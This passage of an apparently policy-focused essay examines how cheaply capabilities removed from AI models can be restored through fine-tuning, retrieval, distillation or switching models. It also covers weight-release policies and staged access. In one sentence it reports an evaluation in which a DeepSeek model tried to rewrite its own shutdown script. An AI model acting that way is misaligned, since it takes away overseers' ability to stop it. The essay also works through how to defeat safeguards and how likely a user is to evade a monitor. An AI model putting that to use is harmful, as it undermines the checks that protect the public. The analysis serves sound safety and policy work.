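Canale recommends measuring an exponent by training models of at least five sizes over a hundredfold range, with the same data and recipe. With five sizes, researchers would need to know the cost at each size to within about 11% to estimate the exponent to within 0.1. The protein study has both an upper and a lower limit on the cost for only three sizes, which span a factor of 20. By Canale's formula, three such sizes would leave an uncertainty of about 0.6 either way even if researchers knew each cost to within 10%, and the range for the largest model's cost is much wider than 10%.

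Extrapolating from small models can also produce errors in a consistent direction. Canale proves that if a quantity is the sum of several power laws with different exponents, the one with the largest exponent increasingly dominates as models grow, so a fit to small models underestimates the value for large ones. In a pilot on models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the compute needed to train away risky stated dispositions grew with an exponent of 0.48 overall, but the exponent between neighbouring sizes rose towards 1 at the top of the range. The protein exponents seem to have fallen with size instead. Recovery may therefore not follow this pattern, and it's unclear whether extrapolation would overestimate or underestimate what it requires.

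Besides being larger, the leading open-weight models differ from these test models in design and in length of training, which mattered in the protein study. Their developers also train them further to follow instructions and reason. Maiwald and colleagues think the rising cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The data are consistent with that, but also with costs that many people could still afford.

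### Data, skill and failed runs

A recovery cost of 0.055% of pretraining is $35 if pretraining cost $63,000 and $55,000 if it cost $100 million, so the total bill matters more than the ratio. Chip time is also only one part of that bill:

total recovery cost = data + labour + (number of runs × chip cost per run)

Suppose someone spends $30,000 on data, $20,000 on an engineer, and $50 on each of 20 fine-tuning runs. The total is $51,000, of which 2% is chip time. A safeguard that tripled the fine-tuning needed would add only $2,000 if the same data could be reused, but it could add far more if it also tripled the data needed.

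The supply of text may therefore matter more than the compute. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 24,453 biology papers that another team had already collected, averaging about 6,200 tokens each. At that length, the text needed to undo Glarou and Jaggi's document filter would fill about 16 papers, and the text needed to undo DETER about 335. Anyone can find a few hundred medical papers for free, but a few hundred good documents on a topic that experts avoid publishing on could be very hard to find. DETER's 20-fold advantage might therefore matter much more for such topics than the few cents of extra compute suggest.

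O'Brien and colleagues expect that a truly dangerous dataset would take considerably more expertise to assemble than WMDP did. But an attacker doesn't need a benchmark and may succeed with worse data.

Data costs add little for protein models today. But Maiwald and colleagues found that their 650-million-parameter models needed data from a virus family to become good at predicting that family's proteins. Filtering out only some families left performance on the others largely intact. This suggests that restricting access to new data on a few dangerous families could raise recovery costs without holding back research on the rest, although it wouldn't affect sequences people already have.

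Published recovery costs also leave out the search for a method that works. The figures from Rathi and Radford and from Glarou and Jaggi cover only the settings that worked best. Both teams could tell when to stop because each had a matching unfiltered model for comparison. Someone with only the public model would need another way to tell whether the capability had come back, which for a dangerous subject might take an expert. Some people couldn't fine-tune a language model without hiring help, as Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge when giving their $50 estimate.

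Developers pay for repeated runs as well. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000, more than seven times the cost of training one model, because they needed several models to test their filters. A developer who adopts a tested filter avoids much of that expense, just as someone who copies a published fine-tuning method avoids much of the search for one.

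## Can a missing capability be supplied from outside the model?

A missing capability can often be supplied from outside the model. A model can answer questions about a subject it never learned if the user gives it a text that contains the answers, and it can learn skills by training on the outputs of a stronger model. Both methods would work even after perfect removal, because they don't rely on knowledge hidden in the weights. Supplying a text takes almost no effort but mainly provides facts. Training on a stronger model's outputs can provide broader skills, but the campaigns that developers reported in 2026 involved millions of exchanges. Someone who can find another open-weight model with the capability intact can use that model instead.

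### An exam with the book open

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use biology they had never been trained on. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 papers in the WMDP forget corpus. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The models took the test both "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract as well.

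The filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well on the open-book version. The filter had kept out facts about biology, but answering these questions only takes the ability to read a short scientific text and find the relevant sentence.

Filtered models that had also gone through circuit breaking did much worse than models that had only been filtered, even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking impairs a model's use of information in the prompt as well as its recall. The drawback is that such a model would presumably also be poor at helping a student or a doctor read a legitimate paper in the same field.

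This protection, like every other defence the team tested, failed when they fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts. That fits the earlier results, since fine-tuning quickly undoes circuit breaking, and filtering never stopped the models from using text they were given.

### What looking something up costs

If an abstract is 400 tokens long, the compute for one of the *Deep Ignorance* models to read it, at two operations per parameter for each token, is

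2 × 6.86 billion parameters × 400 tokens ≈ 5.5 × 10^12 FLOP

At $3.30 per exaFLOP, reading one abstract costs about two-thousandths of a cent. The longest fine-tuning run on these models took roughly three million times as much compute. Fine-tuning happens only once, while the model has to read an abstract for each question, so a user would have to ask about three million questions before fine-tuning became cheaper.

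In practice, supplying a missing fact this way takes as much effort as finding a document that contains it. That might take a few minutes if the fact is on the open web, but it could be impossible if nobody has published it. No change a developer makes to the weights affects how hard the document is to find.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. Their test supports this, because its questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The result shows that a low closed-book score understates what a filtered model can do with the right text, but not that the model gives anyone much help beyond what the text alone provides.

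When the hard part is reading the sources, a model gives the user something that a search tool alone wouldn't. It can go through hundreds of papers overnight, including ones in languages the user doesn't know, and explain the jargon. A developer can't easily remove that ability, because the same general skill makes the model useful for other tasks.

### Facts, know-how and long projects

The open-book test covers single facts, each stated in a short passage that the researchers had already found. O'Brien and colleagues used models without instruction training and asked them one question at a time. They didn't test agents, which search, plan and act over many steps. They also note that real biological capability may require working with images and using tools, which WMDP doesn't measure.

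Practical know-how is harder to look up. People learn much of it by doing the work, and some of it is never written down. A search can't find unwritten knowledge, but an unfiltered model couldn't have learned it from training text either, so filtering makes no difference there. Filtering may matter more for know-how scattered in fragments across thousands of documents. A model trained on all of them may have learned roughly what usually goes wrong, whereas a model that relies on search must first recognise that there is something to look up.

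Small failures also add up over a long project. Suppose a project has 30 steps, and each depends on a fact that the filtered model must find. If the model finds and applies the right fact 95% of the time, and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will complete all 30 steps only 21% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 74% of the time. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore do almost as well as an otherwise identical unfiltered model on single questions and still do much worse on long tasks.

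How far a model that looks up missing knowledge lags behind one that learned it in training depends on whether mistakes show up early. An agent writing software can run the program, see that it fails and try again, but a similar mistake in a laboratory might take weeks to appear. The model's general ability also matters. A stronger model with the same knowledge gap as those in *Deep Ignorance* would probably make better use of what it found.

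Retrieval also requires a model that can read documents. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained can't read a virology paper, and the nearest equivalent to giving them one is to fine-tune them on the missing sequences.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can make removal last, as Lee and colleagues showed with UNDO, but it can also supply a capability the model lacks. In that case, the weaker model (the student) undergoes ordinary fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers to many questions.

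An outsider using a commercial model normally sees only its text, which carries less information than the probabilities that UNDO's students learned from. Written-out reasoning makes up for some of this because it shows a student model how to solve a physics problem, for example, when the answer alone would teach it very little. Companies therefore usually hide their models' full reasoning, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) describes as a prime target for people who copy models without permission. The Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says that the student's ability depends partly on how many outputs the copiers can collect and how much compute they have for training.

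Suppose, for example, that the teacher's developer charges $25 per million tokens of output and an average answer is 2,000 tokens long. A set of 100,000 answers would cost $5,000. Training a 7-billion-parameter student once on those 200 million tokens would take 8.4 exaFLOPs, or only about $28 of chip time.

The Frontier Model Forum points out that a strong model's outputs can replace data that people would otherwise have to curate by hand, which weakens the hope that good data will be the bottleneck. That model's safeguards are supposed to withhold the dangerous parts, but *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that even safeguarded outputs can be useful for training.

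Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a similar result from the company's own research. Distilling a leading model can help the student model gain dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. According to Anthropic, this happens because general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task. The company gives no figures for this effect, so we can't compare it with the effect of fine-tuning on the missing subject.

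Distillation from a teacher model can improve a filtered model's reasoning, but better reasoning can't supply a specific fact that appears in neither the filtered model's training data nor the teacher's answers. The filtered model would still need another source for such facts. But it would probably become better at using any documents it was given, so testing retrieval and distillation separately could underestimate their combined effect.

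### How much copying developers have reported

Anthropic published two sets of figures in 2026 on unauthorised distillation of its Claude models by Chinese companies. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) covers three companies that together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A second report, from September, covers later campaigns.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
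|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | disclosed February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
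| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

The later campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than 11 times the February total. The periods differ too much to treat this as a growth rate, and many of the exchanges were not new training examples. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the results.

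OpenAI has made similar complaints. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still copying American models, according to a memo described in the Taipei Times (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported an attempt, under way by early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, and both companies compete with the ones they accuse. The NSA, CISA and FBI support the general account in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say that six Chinese companies have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that this cut development time and training costs. Some details look wrong. For example, the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among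 the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

The agencies also object to DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. Estimates of recovery costs that count only chip time also leave out the cost of data.

Copying has since become harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new defences cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%. In OpenAI's internal tests, the average success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

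Even so, cutting a campaign of Alibaba's size by 90–99% would leave between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges, and the upper figure is more than MiniMax's whole campaign in the February disclosure. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Whether the new defences are enough therefore depends on how many examples a skill requires.

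These were large companies seeking commercially valuable skills, mostly coding, tool use and reasoning. An individual would struggle to run thousands of accounts, but wouldn't have to if one of these companies published the weights of its distilled model. Anyone could then download the model without paying for the distillation. Anthropic complains that developers have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities.

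### The cheapest route sets the price

The studies of fine-tuning measure the cost of one route. Someone who wants a capability can choose among several, so the cost that matters is

recovery cost = lowest of (fine-tuning, retrieval, distillation, switching to another model)

counting only the routes that reach the level of ability the person needs. Suppose that fine-tuning a filtered model costs $50,000, and that setting up an equally capable model from another developer costs $2,000. A better filter that raised the cost of fine-tuning to $500,000 would make no difference to what this person pays. If the other model didn't exist, and the remaining routes couldn't supply the capability, the same filter would raise the cost tenfold.

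According to Anthropic, the company Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up when Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged that those models' safeguards were weaker.

Open-weight models make switching easier still. Even if someone completely undid the *Deep Ignorance* filter, the resulting model would score well below Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP biology, and anybody can already download Llama. When O'Brien and colleagues discuss the risks of releasing their models, they mention that the models are weaker than similar open ones. The experiment is still a fair test of the method, but the filter on these particular models can hardly have made the capability harder for anyone to obtain.

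Switching to another model means giving up whatever the first model did better, but fine-tuning has side effects too. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their 650-million-parameter models to restore viral knowledge, the loss on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011–0.026, more than the change of at most 0.008 caused by filtering. The increase was still small compared with the gap of 0.36–0.44 on viral proteins that fine-tuning closed.

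New releases can only add ways to obtain a missing capability, so a filter that makes it harder to obtain today may stop doing so when another developer publishes a comparable model without one. Closing off those ways is much harder, because every developer of a comparable open model would have to remove the capability, including from models already in circulation.

The easiest way to supply a missing capability depends on the user's skills. A trained biologist may need only the papers, while a programmer may find fine-tuning easy but not know which papers to use. Someone with neither skill depends on a model that works as downloaded, and filtering could stop that person if no other open model had the capability. Retrieval supplies simple public facts with almost no effort, however good the filter is. Removal is more useful for skills that are hard to assemble from documents and that no other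 open model has, so its value depends partly on marginal risk.

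## What follows for the decision to release weights?

When a removed capability costs little to restore, a developer deciding whether to publish a model should assess the version with that capability restored. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both did this by fine-tuning their own models for dangerous abilities. They published the models because they judged that release would add little to what other open-weight models already made possible. That test is reasonable for a single release, but each release also raises the baseline for the next.

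### Which version to assess

Someone planning harm would use whichever version of a model is most useful, so tests on the published model alone may reveal little about the risk.

A model can score much higher after fine-tuning than before it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Scores measured after unlearning or filtering can be misleading in the same way if people can afford to undo those changes.

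The argument assumes that someone who wants to misuse the capability can pay to restore it and can get suitable data. Getting the data may be harder than paying. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The need for expertise protects against misuse by novices only until an expert publishes a restored model.

It also matters what people could get elsewhere. If R is the full cost of restoring the capability in the new model, including data and labour, and A is the cost of the cheapest alternative, then

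people the release newly enables = those who can afford R but not A

If R is higher than A, the release doesn't enable anyone new. If even the fully restored model couldn't do serious harm, these costs don't matter and the developer has no safety reason to remove anything.

### How the price changes who is deterred

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a certain capability if they had it. Of these, 900 could each spend $1,000, 95 could each spend $200,000, and five could each spend $20 million. The table shows how many of them a release would enable to misuse the capability at three recovery costs.

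| Recovery cost | People who can afford it | Newly enabled if the alternative costs $10 million | Newly enabled if the alternative costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 1,000 | 995 | 900 |
| $80,000 | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| $8 million | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Removing a capability deters nobody if restoring it costs $80. A recovery cost of $80,000 stops the 900 people with the least money. At $8 million, only five people can pay, and they could have afforded the alternative anyway. But if a similar model is available for $2,000, raising the recovery cost from $80,000 to $8 million achieves nothing.

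Raising the cost of restoring a capability also makes it less likely that someone will post a restored model online, because fewer people can afford to make one. Suppose that everyone who can afford to restore the capability does so, and that each of them has a 1% chance of posting the restored model. With 1,000 people, someone is almost certain to post it. With 100 people the chance is 63%, and with five it is 5%.

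A more durable safeguard helps only if it raises the cost of recovery above what some people can spend. In this example, raising the cost from $80 to $800 would deter nobody, while raising it to $1,600 would deter 900 people. Real budgets are more spread out, and nobody has good figures for them. In the recovery runs that researchers have priced, chip time cost at most about $80, though data and labour could bring the total for a real attempt closer to the middle row.

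### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with strong technical skills who could spend seven figures on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's own training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, one of its leading closed models. It had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A score below o3's therefore suggested that gpt-oss was also below that level. To find out how much the release would add to what was already available, OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

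In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four external tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the best of the open models, often by a small margin. Fine-tuning for cybersecurity made little difference. The model still did worse than o3, and neither could break into any of the simulated networks without hints.

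OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision. They judged that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models.

The researchers may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the capabilities already available, because they didn't fine-tune the other open models and so understated what those models could do. They may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't try further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, which is the obvious way to undo a filter.

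That omission may not have mattered much for gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had trained on the full amount. Since removing the text had no visible effect, adding it back might not help much. But a developer relying on a more effective filter would need to test the effect of adding the removed text back.

METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it had adopted. OpenAI would consider only changes that it could make within 14 business days. It told METR that it had set thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance but didn't say what they were, so outsiders can see how gpt-oss scored but not what score would have stopped the release.

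The review also left out better-funded actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could download them without paying for the retraining, so assuming a limit on the attacker's own budget can understate the risk.

### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published the weights of its Inkling model on 15 July 2026 (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). After further testing, it also published the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains both decisions.

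Neither model was among the most capable in the world, so the company mainly asked whether releasing them would add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed. It ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case abilities. It concluded that releasing them was unlikely to add material risk.

Of the outside organisations, only FAR.AI tested the weapons-related and hacking abilities that developers usually want to remove. Scale AI looked at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research at scheming and sabotage.

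Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, since it handles images and audio and is designed for customisation. This is useful to consider alongside test scores because a model can be no more capable than its rivals but cheaper to adapt. Releasing such a model lowers the recovery cost for everyone.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on when it will release weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account. DeepSeek rates each model separately on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

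| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Comparison with fixed "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
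| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No release unless the comparison shows a documented safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek will test every open-weight candidate without the filters that surround its online service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a recent evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them.

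But switching off the filters doesn't restore a removed capability, and it leaves refusal training in place. None of the detailed press accounts mentions a requirement to fine-tune the model before testing it, which could create a loophole. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek can respond to an unacceptable risk by removing the dangerous ability. If it used unlearning to bring an L3 model down to L1, it could publish the weights under the standard procedure on the reported criteria, even if a short fine-tuning run would return the model to L3. The policy gives preference to safeguards that still work after release, but only a fine-tuning test would show whether a safeguard does.

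ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. By 4 December the policy document had disappeared from the company's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which is based on copies users had saved. The article gives no reason, so the policy may have been withdrawn or revised, or the reason may be more trivial.

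### Removing hacking skills before release

Other Chinese developers have started to limit what their open models learn. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding skills, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that Tencent limited the cybersecurity data for its Hy4 model to defensive material. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026) says that Tencent left out material on making hacking tools and breaking into systems, and plans to publish the weights later with a safety test report.

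In experiments, mostly in biology and medicine, capabilities removed by filtering training data have been harder to restore than those removed by unlearning. Hacking ability may take much less extra training to restore, because it draws on general programming skill. Only a fine-tuning test on these models could show how much training it would take.

Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could release a model with much greater cyber capability than any other open model and still meet its aim.

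### Withholding, openness and the options between

The case for withholding a dangerous model rests largely on the fact that a developer can release a withheld model later but can't take back one it has already released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, since people may discover that a model crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. The case for withholding is stronger when removed capabilities can be restored cheaply, because a developer then can't rely on removal to bring a dangerous model back below the threshold.

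The weakness of this position is that someone has to set the threshold, and tests are a poor guide to what a criminal could do. Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Supporters of open weights argue that release helps research and defence and spreads power more widely, and removing capabilities affects each of these benefits differently.

Outside researchers can examine and modify an open-weight model in ways that a paid API rarely allows. Most unlearning experiments used open-weight models such as Llama, so without them there would be much less evidence about which safeguards work. A model without detailed knowledge of pathogens would still be useful for most of this research.

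Releasing weights also limits how much a few companies control. Thinking Machines argues that the people doing a job know best what AI should do in it, and should be able to change their models directly. It also says that open weights let others inspect and revise the assumptions the developer built in. Developers can remove a narrow subject from a model and still keep this benefit, too. The economic value of openness is harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of GDP, but say that direct evidence on advanced open-weight models is limited.

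Removing cyber capabilities conflicts more directly with using open models for defence. Wei (2026) argues in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models aren't inherently safer, using the example of an attack on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Moonshot says open models help more organisations find weaknesses in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But an intruder could use the same models to find those weaknesses. Tencent is trying to preserve the defensive skills without the offensive ones, and it isn't clear how well anyone can separate them.

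Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer open a model only as far as the evidence of safety allows. Thinking Machines similarly wants to use stages short of full release and choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. It points out that a model too risky to publish today may become safe enough later as defences improve.

These proposals avoid an all-or-nothing choice, but the last step is still irreversible. Before taking it, a developer needs to know what the restored model can do and roughly what restoring it would cost. Developers also need to apply similar standards because, as Özcan and colleagues note, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

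### Each release raises the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already get. It makes sense to judge a release this way, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is free to download. The difficulty is that each released model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one.

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small increases in capability could take open models to a dangerous level, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the increase over existing open models. As a hypothetical example, if each new open model were 5% more capable than the best one before it, and every developer considered 5% immaterial, the best open model would still be 63% more capable after ten releases.

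The baseline can also rise quickly. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3, an earlier model than K3.1 Pro. It scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, scored 24% (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In June, a developer with a model as good as Kimi K3 would have had to report a large advance over every open model, but it could have reported no advance once Kimi K3's weights were public.

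Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a small company's network in one of ten attempts. A year earlier, gpt-oss couldn't complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks without hints. The tests differ, so we can't use them to measure how much open models improved, but a model that was "no worse than existing open models" in 2025 was much less capable than one that fits this description now.

Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models, which completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute estimates open models are four to seven months behind closed ones. A developer comparing its model with the closed frontier therefore has only a short time before open models are likely to have the same abilities.

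DeepSeek's tiers have this weakness too. A model that matches the leading closed models is L3, but it would drop to L2 when better closed models appeared and to L1 when another open model overtook it, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. Only the red lines are a fixed standard, and DeepSeek doesn't require L1 models to be compared with them. DeepSeek does ask staff to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. These records could reveal a gradual rise in risk, but that would help only if DeepSeek acted on them.

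Developers also have less reason to remove capabilities if each considers only the effect of its own model. If five developers are about to publish similar models, each can truthfully say that filtering its own would make no difference, and all five may then publish unfiltered models. Filtering all five could make a difference, provided no comparable unfiltered model was already public. The steps by Moonshot and Tencent, along with similar plans that 观察者网 reports at Alibaba, are therefore worth more together than separately. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) finds that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and hasn't yet decided how to balance them, so it is unclear whether this restraint will last.

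Developers could instead compare each model with what was available on a fixed date, so that small increases would add up. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated as defences improve, and it would eventually block models that add nothing to what people can already do. An absolute limit avoids both problems if it describes a level of harm that the restored model must not make possible. Someone would still have to translate that limit into test scores, and outsiders can check the result only if developers publish the scores that would stop a release.

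## What can staged access do that removal cannot?

Staged access means opening a model to more people in steps, and taking each step only when the evidence supports it. While the weights are private, the developer can watch how people use the model, repair its safeguards and switch it off. Removing a capability provides none of this control, and publishing the weights ends it permanently. Staged access can also give defenders time to prepare, though recent estimates suggest only around half a year even for a leading model.

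### The stages before publication

According to the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, companies that keep the weights can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards when weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Thinking Machines suggests vetted access for defenders, monitored access and hosted fine-tuning as steps towards open weights. A developer could also share the weights with a few chosen organisations first.

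| Stage | What the developer can still see | What it can still repair or withdraw | What it must keep paying for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | Every request and who sent it | Safeguards, accounts and the model itself | Checking applicants, running the model |
| Monitored public service | Every request, but often not who is really behind it | The same | Running the model, reviewing alerts, closing fraudulent accounts |
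| Hosted fine-tuning | Requests and customers' training data | The same, plus every customised version | Testing each customised version |
| Weights shared with selected organisations | What the recipients report | Future versions only | Checking recipients, enforcing contracts |
| Public weights | Almost nothing | Future versions only | Nothing, unless it chooses to |

Opening a service to the public greatly increases the work of monitoring it. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Clearing those 10,000 false alarms at two minutes each would take about 40 full-time staff. Removal is mostly a one-off expense, but a developer has to pay for monitoring as long as the service runs.

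With hosted fine-tuning, customers send their training data to the company, which trains a customised version of the model and runs it for them. Thinking Machines' Tinker service saves hardware by training small adapters, so that many customised versions can share one copy of the model's core parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If the company keeps the adapters on its own servers, it can delete one customer's version without affecting anyone else's.

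The company has to test the customised model as well as screen the training data, because Doshi and Stickland restored unlearned knowledge with ordinary web pages. Running all 3,668 WMDP questions, at about 150 tokens each, on a model with 8 billion parameters would take 0.009 exaFLOPs, or three cents of chip time. If the knowledge has come back, the company can suppress it again by adding weights once, as McKinney and colleagues describe.

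A developer that shares the weights with selected organisations loses most of the control it would have with hosted fine-tuning. Recipients can fine-tune the model without the developer seeing how, and only a contract stops them from passing it on. Contracts are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used by the Chinese military although the licence prohibited it. Even careful recipients can lose a copy. If 50 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%.

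### Why weak removal is worth more on a private model

Unlearning does little to protect public weights, but it can be much more useful on a monitored service.

Suppose someone needs to send 40 requests to get the dangerous help they want. The monitor catches only 2% of such requests, but the company closes the account at the first catch. This person has a 45% chance of finishing unnoticed:

chance of finishing unnoticed = (1 − share of requests caught)^(number of requests)

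If unlearning makes the model so unreliable on the subject that the person needs 200 requests, the chance of avoiding detection falls to 2%. Neither safeguard is strong, but unlearning gives the monitor more opportunities to catch someone. Once the weights are public, the monitor catches none of the requests, however many the person makes.

The example assumes that each attempt is caught or missed independently and that a banned user can't return. Neither is quite true, since the companies that copied Claude used thousands of accounts. O'Brien and colleagues see a use for data filtering in private models too, because classifiers that screen prompts can stop many attacks but are unlikely to stop all.

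### Different versions for different users

A developer can also use removal to decide who gets which abilities. This follows the security principle of "least privilege", which gives people only the permissions their work requires. Most users of a language model don't need detailed virology, but a vaccine laboratory might.

The modular models of Roland and colleagues are designed for staged access. A company runs one model and switches on the virology module only for authorised users. Four modules can be combined in 16 ways, and data filtering would need a separate training run for each. Modules add at most 10% to the active parameters in the part of each layer that contains them. With the modules off, models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters behaved much like models trained on filtered data, although the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once. In a test on children's stories,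 the modules still separated the topics, though somewhat less well, as the number of removable topics rose from four to 20.

Roland and colleagues also suggest deleting the modules before publishing the weights. The developer would then have to guard the modules indefinitely. In their 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49.2 million parameters, which would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. If one leaked, anyone with the public core could add it back without fine-tuning, however much fine-tuning the core alone would have needed to regain the capability. Giving trusted users access to the modules through a service is therefore safer than sending them copies.

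Modules don't help much when a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one. Roland and colleagues say it may then be impossible to separate the two cleanly with any method. They also expect adding modules to a commercial system to take significant effort.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement in a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*. A filtered model can still use text it is given, which is a weakness if the model is public. A company that keeps the model private could connect it to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only. The company would run the same weights for everyone, and it could log each search, correct the documents and cut off a user immediately.

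The company would have to leave out circuit breaking, because it makes a model worse at reading such papers. A trusted user could also copy documents out of the database a few at a time and eventually have enough for someone to fine-tune an open model. Limits on how much each person can retrieve would slow this down.

### Controlling the data instead of the model

Biological models especially need outside controls. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that a model of proteins or genomes can't detect what its user intends, so it can't refuse a request. Developers also tend to publish such models, which prevents them from monitoring use. They can still restrict the data that someone would need to restore a missing ability.

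Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of control in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, with restrictions that increase at each level.

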